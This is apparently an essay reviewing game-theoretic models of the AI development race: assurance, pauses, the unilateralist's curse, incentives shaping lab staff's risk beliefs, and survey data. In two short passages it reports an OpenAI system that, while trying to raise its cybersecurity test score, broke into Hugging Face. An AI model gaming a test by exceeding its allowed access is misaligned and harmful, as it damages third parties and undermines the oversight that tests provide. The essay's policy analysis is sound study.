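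| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is | Delay if it starts at 10% | Delay if it starts at 50% | Delay if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its current level | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 1.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1 year | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If safety research is very slow, waiting is worthwhile only when the danger is extreme, while very fast research soon makes further waiting unnecessary. If the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers it by one percentage point, but 2.5% of people die during that year.

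That 2.5% is about three times the actual death rate of 0.8%. Bostrom's model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, although most people alive today are decades from death, so it overstates the harm of a short delay. With 0.8% in the formula, someone who starts at 10% should wait about four and a half years instead of launching at once.

A pause is also often optimal in Bostrom's more elaborate models, but a late one. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then study that system and use it in their research. In many of these models, it is best to wait between a few months and a few years at that point before full deployment. In some, it is also best to reach that point sooner. In one scenario, where AGI would otherwise be five years away, the best launch date comes 3.7 years early. He calls the approach "swift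 to harbor, slow to berth". People at the labs read the paper, including Jack Clark of Anthropic, who covered it in his newsletter (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*).

Someone who reasons like this might refuse a joint pause today and accept one later. Bostrom suggested that if American and Chinese projects were equally advanced as they approached dangerous systems, both might suspend large training runs for a fixed time, while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. This is close to the year or two that Shulman thought most worried leaders would want. The harm from delay therefore gives someone who fears a catastrophe a good reason to reject a long ban, but a much weaker reason to reject every slowdown. According to Bostrom, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban because they regard catastrophe as almost certain, seem to favour building superintelligence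 eventually.

Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argued that waiting until AI matched people would make a pause harder to arrange. By then the industry would have more momentum, and a single company that broke the pause would have less far to go.

### Whose lives count

Bostrom's calculations cover only people alive today. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), objected that this leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. He also doubted that most people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in return for living to 1,000. He wanted at least a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone built superintelligence, and noted that Bostrom's paper did not discuss consent.

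Bostrom had said he was analysing one moral perspective, not recommending a policy. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he would not endorse this perspective as a complete view, but that governments come closer to following it than to weighing all possible future people equally. Other participants thought he had left out important possibilities, such as that AI might leave most people in permanent servitude to a powerful few, or that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence.

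Barnett makes a more unusual argument about the distant future, which is that if AI destroyed humanity, the AI systems would probably survive and build their own civilisation. He thinks this would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but not the end of all intelligent life. It would be almost as bad as that if the AI civilisation had no value. Barnett thinks it could have value, but many of his critics doubt it.

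The choice of whose lives to count also affects Barnett's claim that developers' interests match society's. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks. An executive who hopes to live for centuries may sincerely weigh the danger to himself and still take a risk that is too high for humanity as a whole. However, Bostrom's results suggest that people who are young, healthy and comfortable have reason to wait longer than those who are old, sick or poor. A wealthy founder in good health should therefore be more patient than most, unless profit or glory matters more to him.

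### Whether a slowdown would make AI safer

Barnett thinks that the probability of AI causing human extinction is very low and that delay would barely reduce it. He argues that planes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, discovered what went wrong and fixed it. He expects the same of AI, and points out that language models have become better at doing what users want and at staying within safety guidelines. In his view, halting development would mostly interrupt this process.

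This works for accidents like air crashes, which leave people to learn from them, but not for extinction. One commenter on Barnett's essay added that society adapts more easily to gradual change, which makes learning from experience a reason to go more slowly. In July 2026, after Barnett wrote the essay, an OpenAI system trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test broke into the company Hugging Face. Altman said this had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. The failure gave OpenAI something to learn from, as Barnett would expect, but the company decided it had to stop to learn from it.

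The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, drew the opposite lesson from a case of poor containment that summer. It agreed that developers should take a loss of control seriously, but it wanted better test environments rather than a pause. It argued that a pause would let attackers catch up with defenders' technology.

Kapoor and Narayanan make a related argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but they say AI has no comparable bottleneck and that models anyone can download are only months behind the best. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, governments would have to license models, restrict open ones and perhaps control what researchers publish. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society more resilient. Software has been better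 than people at finding security flaws for years, and it became a standard defensive tool because defenders could use it too. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend guarding against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA better and tracking dangerous materials more closely.

They admit that governments have invested little in such defences. They also accept that checking models before release could give defenders more time to prepare, which is a main reason people give for wanting a slowdown. Their argument deals mostly with people who misuse AI. Screening DNA orders would help against a terrorist, but would do much less about an AI system that its own developer could not control.

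Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later calls for caution, or turn into a permanent ban. Enforcing it might require an oppressive system of control. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. Work might also move to secret military programmes or to less careful countries.

Someone who opposes a pause only because work would move elsewhere has no reason to reject a joint slowdown that everyone could verify, and may be facing a collective action problem. Shulman, for example, opposes a pause by the United States alone because it would narrow the American lead and leave less time for safety work at the most dangerous stage. He compares it to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons while Russia and China kept theirs. But he supports an international agreement under which governments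 would jointly restrain their own companies.

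## The case that the race persists for lack of assurance

Several writers think AI developers are in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. On this view, developers race only because they lack assurance that their rivals will stop.

Grace argued for this in 2022 by changing an ordinary arms race one step at a time. In the ordinary race, a country loses 1 unit by building weapons, and takes 10 units from its rival if it has more weapons. Building is the better choice whatever the rival does. Grace then supposed that if either country builds, both lose 10 units and neither takes anything from the other. In that case neither should build, even if the other does, because it would only lose 1 more unit.

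An intermediate case has a 50% chance of destruction if anyone builds. A country that builds alone expects to lose 1 unit, since building uses up 1 and the country is as likely to lose 10 more as to gain 10. If both build, each expects to lose 6, and a country that holds back while its rival builds expects to lose 10. So each should do whatever the other does. With these payoffs, the game is an arms race if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and neither country should ever build if it is above 90%. Grace stressed that she had made up the numbers, and concluded only that it is far from obvious that AI is an arms race.

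She explained more simply in Time magazine the next year that one side can win an arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compared the labs to cities rushing to haul in wooden horses before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Grace wrote that the labs are certainly racing, but that this does not show racing is good for them. People cite the race to justify endangering others and to dismiss coordination as hopeless, and both arguments work only if racing is in the labs' interest.

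Grace also built a model in which a developer can do best by going slowly, even against a rival that puts everything into speed. In one example, an unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom. If the developer puts all its effort into safety, it gives up its 50% chance of finishing first, but half of its safety work also protects the rival's system. The developer gains more from bringing the likely winner halfway to full safety than from a chance of winning with an unsafe system. This result depends on the rival using the safety work, and a friend of Grace's doubted that it would. Grace thought her models were probably not very good, though better than the intuitions behind racing.

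### How belief about risk changes the game

A philosophy teacher set out a simpler model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026). Two developers can each build superintelligence or hold back. If neither builds, each gets 0. If only one builds, it has a probability p of losing control of its system and causing a catastrophe, in which case both get D. Otherwise the builder gets W for winning and the other gets L for losing. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system matters, because it can defeat or prevent any later one.

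Suppose a developer knows that its rival will hold back. It gets 0 if it also holds back and (1 − p)W + pD if it builds, where D is negative. Holding back is better if p|D| is greater than (1 − p)W, or equivalently, if p is greater than W/(W + |D|). This threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

If the rival builds, a developer gains (1 − p)(W − L)/2 by building too instead of holding back. This gain is positive unless catastrophe is certain, because the second builder adds nothing to the danger the rival has already created, as in the model by Abraham and colleagues.

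The table shows every payoff when W is 1, L is −0.5 and D is −9.

| Outcome for one developer | Payoff | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | (1 − p)W + pD | 0.90 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both build | (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD | 0.16 | −0.21 | −1.60 |
| It holds back, the rival builds | (1 − p)L + pD | −0.59 | −0.93 | −2.20 |
| Game | | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

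An agreement becomes worth having once the developers put the risk at about 2.7%, and at 10% neither would want to break it. The value they place on each outcome stays the same, so whether they have a collective action problem, and which kind, depends only on how large they believe the risk is. New evidence about how well people can control AI could therefore change the diagnosis without changing anyone's goals.

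The teacher was answering two well-known arguments for racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control would be extremely unstable, because countries would be tempted to break out of it and would fear that others might. Above the threshold, countries are no longer tempted to break out, but they still fear that others might. Hunter Ash argued on social media that nuclear deterrence is no guide to AI, because a country can build a bomb without using it but can't build a superintelligence without using it. He thought restraint would make sense only if the chance of doom were well above 50%. In the model, the threshold is that high only if the harm from a catastrophe is no greater than the benefit of winning.

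The threshold depends on neither L nor the odds of winning. Fear of a Chinese victory therefore strengthens the case for joining a race that has begun, but not for starting one.

The payoff of 0 for joint restraint represents a ban, under which nobody ever gets the benefits of superintelligence. A pause could be worth more. If both developers wait until they can build safely and then compete on equal terms, each expects (W + L)/2, or 0.25, and the threshold for restraint falls from 10% to 7.5%. At 1%, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma instead of a deadlock, because a safe race later is better than a slightly dangerous one now, as long as the delay itself does no harm.

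The teacher thought that most Western lab leaders already took the danger seriously enough for cooperation to make sense in their own judgment. Amodei and Musk have put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more, while Altman and Hassabis have said only that the risk is not zero. Whether a leader is in a stag hunt also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. Someone who says 25% is in a stag hunt if a catastrophe is more than three times as bad as winning is good. At 10% it must be more than nine times as bad, and at 2% more than 49 times.

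### How sure each side has to be

A stag hunt can still end in a race that nobody wanted. A developer unsure whether its rival will hold back has to weigh the danger of starting an unnecessary race against the danger of being left behind. It should hold back only if the rival is likely enough to do the same, and the model gives the minimum probability required.

| p | Confidence needed if L is −0.5 | Confidence needed if L is −9 |
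|---|---|---|
| 11% | 87% | 98% |
| 15% | 56% | 89% |
| 20% | 38% | 80% |
| 50% | 9% | 38% |

The last column is for a developer that thinks losing to its rival would be as bad as a catastrophe. Fear of losing cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can easily determine whether the developers race. Just above the threshold, even a small doubt that the rival will hold back is enough to start the race.

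Katzke and Futerman (2024) were more optimistic, arguing in *The Manhattan Trap* that states would need little assurance. They accepted two premises of the usual case for an American race to superintelligence: that it would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and act mainly to survive. But they argued that the same premises give strong reasons not to race. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack before the project was finished. A system able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if it escaped control. And whoever controlled it inside the United States could dominate the rest of the country, ending the democracy that the race was supposed to protect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis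 over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

Katzke and Futerman gave each country a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will too, so an agreement could work even with very imperfect checks on compliance. But the threshold is this low only because a joint race is assumed to be almost as bad as falling behind. A government that thought it had a good chance of winning safely would want much more assurance that its rival would hold back.

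A government that cares about survival could still race. Suppose the United States thinks that its superintelligence has a 10% chance of escaping control, and that China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States does not. If it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it builds, because building carries a 10% chance of disaster and holding back carries a 20% chance. Katzke and Futerman replied that each country would hold back if it believed the other would, since building also risks war and the loss of democracy. Even without those added risks, the United States would do better to hold back if an agreement cut the chance of China building a superintelligence to below 10%.

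Their argument is about governments and applies less directly to companies. A lab that falls behind cannot bomb its competitor's data centres, although its government might.

### What the winner would get

Racing is also less attractive if winning is worth less than its supporters think. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, started with a prisoner's dilemma in which joint restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, a joint race 2 and restraint alone 0. They then changed the payoffs in three steps:

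- They lowered a joint race from 2 to 1 because it makes several kinds of catastrophe likelier.
- They lowered racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not gain lasting dominance.
- They raised joint restraint from 3 to 5 because countries that cooperate could also share safety research and reduce the risk of war.

The result is a stag hunt, but the dangers of a race matter less to this conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum subtracted these dangers only from the payoff when both sides race, which leaves a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes only when the prize shrinks and cooperation becomes more valuable. In the teacher's model, the danger also reduces the payoff for building alone, so it can change the game by itself.

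They gave several reasons to doubt that winning the race would bring dominance. A country slightly behind the leader might still be able to defend itself, so the leader might need a large lead to dominate. Such a lead is hard to keep, because a capable state could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where level five can withstand the best-resourced states. Recursive self-improvement could still create a large lead, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI.

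They also thought that a race would make safety research less effective. Tests that reveal a dangerous system are of little use if the lab won't stop for fear of falling behind its rivals. And if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum took no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race whatever happens. They thought such certainty was unrealistic, and that a country makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. In 2025 they did not believe governments were racing yet, because state spending on frontier AI was fairly small and researchers still moved between leading labs and countries. If they were right, a government that assumed a race was inevitable could have started one.

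### When one country is ahead

The models so far mostly treat the two sides as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for one country being ahead of the other. Dung is also one of its seven authors, and two others work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call for a ban.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that wins after choosing to pause has none. A safe win is worth 1, and C measures the harm of a catastrophe on the same scale. They call the pause a moratorium, but a country that chooses it can still build superintelligence first. This makes the pause closer to slow, completely safe development than to a ban, and so more attractive than holding back in the teacher's model.

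Suppose the winner takes everything, and the more capable country is very likely to finish first. If the two countries are equal, their formulas give three results:

- If C is below about 1.6, both race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, both may race or both may pause, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If C is above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

If uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence doubles, the two limits fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Neither country can then be confident that racing would bring victory, so each gives up less by holding back.

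Now suppose one country is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. Once C is above about 1.4, the leader pauses whatever the other does, because racing adds danger to a contest it would probably win anyway. The country behind keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. Above 3.6 both pause, and neither needs assurance, because the country behind can work out that the leader will pause. In this model, a lack of assurance is mainly a problem for close rivals.

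Roussel and colleagues argued that people increasingly believe losing control of AI would be very harmful, citing open letters, polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. But public concern does not necessarily change what a government values, and the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title. Roussel and colleagues themselves accepted that competition still dominated.

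### Firms that can watch each other

In all these models, each side chooses once, but real companies can speed up or slow down as they learn what their rivals are doing. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm's technology is ahead of safety research, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The firms care only about profits, so any restraint they show is selfish.

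Suppose that full-speed development adds 20% a year to a firm's own profits and takes 10% a year off its rival's. Safety advances at half that speed, and both firms discount future profits by 30% a year. If one firm alone slows to the pace of safety, it gives up 10 percentage points of profit growth a year. If both slow down, each gives up only 5 points, because its rival's slower progress hurts it less. A joint slowdown is worthwhile if the yearly risk of disaster is above 5%, but slowing alone is worthwhile only if the risk is above 10%.

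| Yearly risk when AI is ahead of safety | What can last if firms see each other's progress at once | Longest delay in seeing it at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Racing | None |
| 6% | Racing or pacing | 10.5 months |
| 8% | Racing or pacing | 3.5 years |
| 9% | Racing or pacing | 6 years |
| 11% | Pacing | Any |

In the middle rows, the firms face an assurance problem. In a similar example, Fudenberg and Koh found that a leading firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing. That loss is small, but slowing first is still not worthwhile because it does not persuade the rival to follow.

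When the two firms see each other's progress immediately, their game is never a lasting prisoner's dilemma. If one speeds up, the other responds right away, so neither gets to race alone. A delay makes speeding up tempting again, because a firm can build a lead before its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh had in mind the gap between the models that labs use internally and those they have released, and suggested that outside evaluators could shorten the delay. With any delay, joint racing also remains an equilibrium, even at 11%.

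The firms may also wait too long to slow down. With the same figures and a risk of 8%, two equal firms will pause only if safety can catch up within about a year. If catching up would take longer, they keep racing, because pausing would sacrifice growth while the danger continued. This result is partly due to the example's assumption that the risk stays constant until safety has caught up completely.

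The version with a delay probably understates the effect of secrecy, because it assumes that a system poses no danger until the firm releases it. The OpenAI system that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test.

### Where the assurance view could fail

People in charge may value winning far more than these models assume. One reader of the teacher's post pointed out that building superintelligence quickly could let an individual live almost forever instead of dying of old age. With Bostrom's life expectancies, winning adds 1,360 years to a person's life and a catastrophe takes away 40, so restraint is the better choice for that person only if the chance of catastrophe is above 97%.

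A rival's safe superintelligence could extend that person's life just as well, so L would be about as high as W. Below 97%, such a leader would want somebody to build superintelligence and would reject a ban, however well the parties could verify compliance. The teacher replied that government officials probably do not think about life extension this way, though lab chiefs might.

Another weakness is the assumption that only the first system matters. Roussel and colleagues listed it among their model's limitations, since a country that loses the race might still build its own superintelligence. Suppose that in the teacher's model each of two systems has a separate 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. If both developers build, the total risk is 36% and each has an expected payoff of −3.08. A developer that holds back while its rival builds has an expected payoff of −2.20. Each developer should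 therefore hold back whatever its rival does, so the game is no longer a stag hunt. Holding back would be better even if the second system raised the risk only from 20% to 27%.

This makes restraint easier in theory, but it also makes a lack of assurance a weaker explanation for the actual race. A developer with these payoffs would stop without any promise from its rivals. A developer that keeps building must think that the danger is smaller, that winning is worth more, or that its own system would add very little to the risk its rivals have already created.

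## How disagreement about risk can itself cause a race

In most of the models above, both sides have the same estimate of the danger. Real developers disagree about the danger, and their disagreement can start a race that only one side sees as a collective action problem.

This example uses the payoffs from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, with W at 1, L at −0.5 and D at −9. One developer puts the chance of catastrophe, p, at 20% and the other at 1%. The table shows how each would value the four outcomes.

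| Outcome | Value to the worried developer | Value to the unworried developer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only the worried developer builds | −1.00 | −0.59 |
| Only the unworried developer builds | −2.20 | 0.90 |
| Both build | −1.60 | 0.16 |

The unworried developer does better by building, whatever the other does. The worried developer can predict this, so it builds too, because its payoff is −1.60 if it builds and −2.20 if it holds back while the other builds. It would sign a joint ban, but the unworried developer would refuse, because it values the race at 0.16 and a ban at 0. The unworried developer would also refuse a pause followed by a safe race, which is worth 0.25 to it before counting any loss from the delay, if it expected that loss to exceed about 9% of the value of winning.

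If asked whether they would slow down together, the worried developer would honestly answer "yes, but not alone" and the other would honestly answer "no". Development starts because the two disagree about risk, and the worried developer joins in because of competition. They could still make a deal in which the worried developer compensates the other for accepting a ban, since a ban would leave the worried developer 1.60 better off and the other only 0.16 worse off.

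Whether the unworried developer refuses a ban also depends on how bad it is to lose the race. The original model sets L, the payoff from losing, at −1. With that payoff, the developer values the race at −0.09, so it would accept a ban, though it would break the ban if nobody could notice.

Two developers who are both worried about AI risk can still race if each wrongly thinks the other is unworried. An executive who publicly dismisses the danger may therefore lead rivals who take it seriously to speed up.

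*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to think that beliefs about the danger make no difference. In its model, the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe hurts every player equally. The catastrophe therefore cancels out when a player compares deploying its system with waiting, so worried and unworried players race alike. A greater danger only widens what the paper calls the "suicide region", in which players deploy even though they expect to end up worse off. In the model described earlier, by contrast, the catastrophe cancels out only if a rival is certain to build. Worry can therefore restrain developers as long as none of them is going ahead regardless, but the more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will.

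### One optimist is enough

In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied situations in which any one of several people can take a step that affects everyone, and each will take it if they think it would do more good than harm. The person with the most favourable estimate of the step's effects then decides for the whole group, and that estimate is likely to be too favourable.

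Suppose, for example, that building superintelligence would be good for the world if the chance of catastrophe were below 10%, but the true chance is 20%. Five well-meaning developers estimate it at 35%, 25%, 20%, 14% and 6%. Their average is correct, and four of them correctly decide not to build, but the fifth builds. Any of the others who would rather win a race than lose it then has a reason to join, so one estimate that is too low can start a race among all five.

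In the version by Bostrom and colleagues, the step has a true value of −1, and each person's estimate contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that the value is positive. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is 29% with two people, about 50% with four and 82% with ten. This happens even though nobody is selfish and the estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. Adding people makes the group's average estimate more accurate, but the highest estimate tends to be further above the true value.

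They also give a possible example from the first nuclear arms race. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which led to Britain's own project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. He had misjudged a rival's progress, which AI developers also have to guess.

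*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people wrongly assume the curse affects every kind of actor. A fully rational person would see that their estimate decides the matter only when everyone else's is lower, and would adjust for this. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that if such steps are good as often as they are bad, each of four people should act only on an estimate above 1, instead of above 0. In the example, this cuts the chance of a mistake from 50% to 9%. But a developer in a race loses the lead if it discounts its own optimism in this way and its rivals do not discount theirs.

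The curse is weaker when people make the same mistakes. AI labs read the same research and hire each other's staff, so five labs may amount to only two or three independent judgements. If all their errors were identical, the chance of a mistake would stay at 16% however many labs there were.

Barnett agreed that the least concerned developers could push ahead despite a high risk of disaster, but he pointed out that the most concerned people could also delay AI's benefits for too long if they were able to slow everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues' model covers this case too, with the signs reversed. If a project has a true value of +1 and any of five bodies can veto it, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly block it.

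According to Barnett, which of these errors matters more depends on whether rapid progress is good overall. It also depends on who can act alone. Today a lab can build without its rivals' permission, so the optimists have the advantage. If a treaty required every member's consent to resume development, the pessimists would have the advantage.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without society's consent. Bostrom and colleagues accepted that much progress has come from dissidents, and that their own advice might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers. But society can usually recover from a dissident's mistake, whereas it might not recover from a mistaken decision to build superintelligence.

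### Who founds, funds and joins AI companies

The developers in these examples make random errors. Real companies probably have more optimists than chance would produce, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone is less likely to found an AI company, invest in one or work for one.

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* describes a hypothetical company that must either take a 10% chance of destroying the world or lose 20% of its market share. On purely financial grounds it would take the gamble, because the end of the world would be no worse for it financially than bankruptcy. Its employees would rather live, but people's estimates of the risk vary, and if the company hires only those whose estimates are low enough, they will all sincerely support the gamble. This can happen without anyone planning it, for example if managers simply hire people who seem to fit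 in.

An OpenAI employee who writes as leogao replied that selective hiring is "very real". In leogao's view, many people who take extinction seriously refuse to join the company, and others leave, largely because of stress. Leogao guessed that the vast majority of those who stay do not consider extinction a serious possibility, and that perhaps most do not truly believe in AGI. This is one person's impression, and the 1,200 signatures on the July 2026 letter suggest that concern is fairly common in the labs. But each time someone like Jacob Coxon leaves, the staff as a whole becomes slightly more willing to race.

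Some worried people do join because, like the leaders Shulman described, they trust their own company more than its rivals. They resemble the worried developer in the table. Another participant in the discussion found it troubling that people at many AI companies think this about their own company, since they cannot all be right.

Selection can also favour people who mind a catastrophe less. In a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun described a participant at an AI conference who worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge after AGI. Sun did not think this view was common in the labs. Someone with a mild version of it, who thought a catastrophe only as bad as winning is good, would build alone at any risk below 50%, instead of below 10%.

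New companies can undo restraint by the old ones. Barnett founded a new company, Mechanize, which wants to make it possible to automate all valuable work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett and his Mechanize colleagues Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote that critics say their work will destroy the world, and argued that the best-known case for that fear lacks evidence. If every leading lab agreed to slow down, people who share their view could start another lab, and the least worried investors could fund it. The curse therefore depends on how many people could enter the race, including those who have not yet done so. The enormous cost of frontier training keeps that number small, but a slowdown would make entry more tempting because newcomers could catch up.

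### How a race can change what people believe

Selection sorts people by the beliefs they already have, but competition may also change those beliefs. Nate Sharpe, whose essay *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?* had called the race a coordination problem, partly accepted Barnett's objection and recast his claim as one about motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach conclusions one would like to be true. He argued that developers have powerful incentives not to think too hard about the downsides, and that the risks are uncertain and spread across everyone. If he is right, competition is partly responsible for the disagreement that Barnett offered as an alternative explanation.

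One incentive is money. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* pointed out in 2024 that nearly all staff at AI companies, including those who decide whether new models are safe to release, receive much of their pay in shares. Those shares would probably fall in value if the company stopped building AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith promised to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see his shares lose value, but he still recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives".

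*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, by a former researcher on cognitive bias, explains that the tendency to confirm what one already believes operates at several stages of thinking, so a small bias can compound into a large one when the subject is complicated. Suppose someone's evidence points to a 20% risk, but wishful thinking lowers the figure by a fifth at each of four stages, leaving them at about 8%. With the payoffs above, that is below the 10% threshold, so they would build even if their rivals had stopped.

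Status has a similar effect. Sun said that "doomer" had become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, used for people seen as pessimists who would have blocked the Industrial Revolution. She thought the label steered impressionable young people away from careful work, which matters because so few people can build frontier AI. Technical safety research has suffered less from this stigma, partly because eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about AI's risks.

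Momentum can produce risky choices without any change of belief. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had participants choose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. Choosing unsafe development more often raised a participant's own risk of a setback. Early momentum, reactions to the opponent and fear of falling behind led people to make unsafe choices, even when they had no particular taste for risk. A setback hurt only the person who had risked it, so the experiment did not test whether people would endanger everyone. The results are still a reason not to infer from a lab's speed that its leaders think the danger is small.

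### Whether the bias is one-sided

People who warn about AI have incentives too. When *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* appeared on an online forum in early 2026, one reader, Nick Laing, found it hard to trust arguments against doom from people whose business was accelerating AI. Another, Yarrow Bouchard, replied that the same logic applied to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000 to warn about extinction.

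Thomas Kwa, who had worked at MIRI, thought these incentives were much weaker. A researcher on OpenAI's Preparedness team starts at $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in shares, while Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded. Another participant thought the main bias was that both sides earn far more by treating AI as hugely important than they could by working on malaria.

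Barnett agreed that he stood to profit far more from his views than Yudkowsky did. But he had publicly doubted the case for AI risk since at least 2023, before he thought of starting a company. He also believed that social circles influence people more than money does. Yudkowsky said a donor had given him cryptocurrency partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. Yudkowsky had also changed MIRI's mission twice, first in 2001, when he told a funder who wanted rapid progress that alignment might be a problem.

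Bouchard was right that both sides have something to gain. But even if both were equally biased, the effects would differ, because a single overconfident founder can speed up the race, while an overpaid pessimist at a charity cannot slow it alone. If Barnett's views did come before his company, his case is an example of selection. His point about social circles does not rule out competition as an influence, since AI companies shape their staff's social circles.

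### Which came first, the belief or the incentive

The simplest evidence is what people said before they had anything to gain. Barnett and Yudkowsky both cited such statements. Researchers could also compare lab employees' risk estimates from before they were hired with their estimates a few years later. If selection matters most, recruits will already be less worried than similar people who did not join, and their views will change little afterwards. If incentives matter most, their estimates will fall as their shareholdings grow.

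Rising risk estimates among people who leave a lab would be harder to interpret, because growing fear may have made them leave. Changes that employees do not choose would be more informative. For example, if a lab started paying its risk evaluators in cash instead of shares, researchers could check whether the evaluators' judgements became more cautious than those of colleagues whose pay stayed the same.

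The whistleblower support group AIWI has designed an anonymous survey on risk for staff at six frontier labs. It could reveal concerns that staff hide from their employers, but not concerns they have talked themselves out of. One participant in the forum exchange noted that motivated reasoning is largely self-deception, so people can sincerely hold a convenient belief and even make sacrifices for it.

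Some experts may also be less concerned about risk because they are unfamiliar with AI safety research. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to that research. To separate ignorance from incentives, researchers could show such experts the main arguments on both sides and then ask them again to estimate the risk. If those with no financial stake changed their estimates and those with large shareholdings did not, incentives would be the more likely explanation.

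A credible offer of a joint slowdown would be another test of whether executives' low estimates of the risk come from the evidence or from the race, because they could then agree that AI is dangerous without falling behind. Executives who had relied on the evidence would have no reason to revise their estimates, but those influenced by the race might begin to find the danger more plausible. A developer that had always refused a joint slowdown might then accept one.

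## What surveys show about beliefs and wishes

Researchers have asked thousands of people how dangerous they think AI is, but far fewer how fast they want it to develop. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is fairly likely may still not want a slowdown.

### What AI researchers wanted in 2023

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 responded. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in a journal in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts asked a random subset of participants what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, with the instruction "Assume any change in speed affects all projects equally." The *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*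 reports that 675 people answered this question.

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

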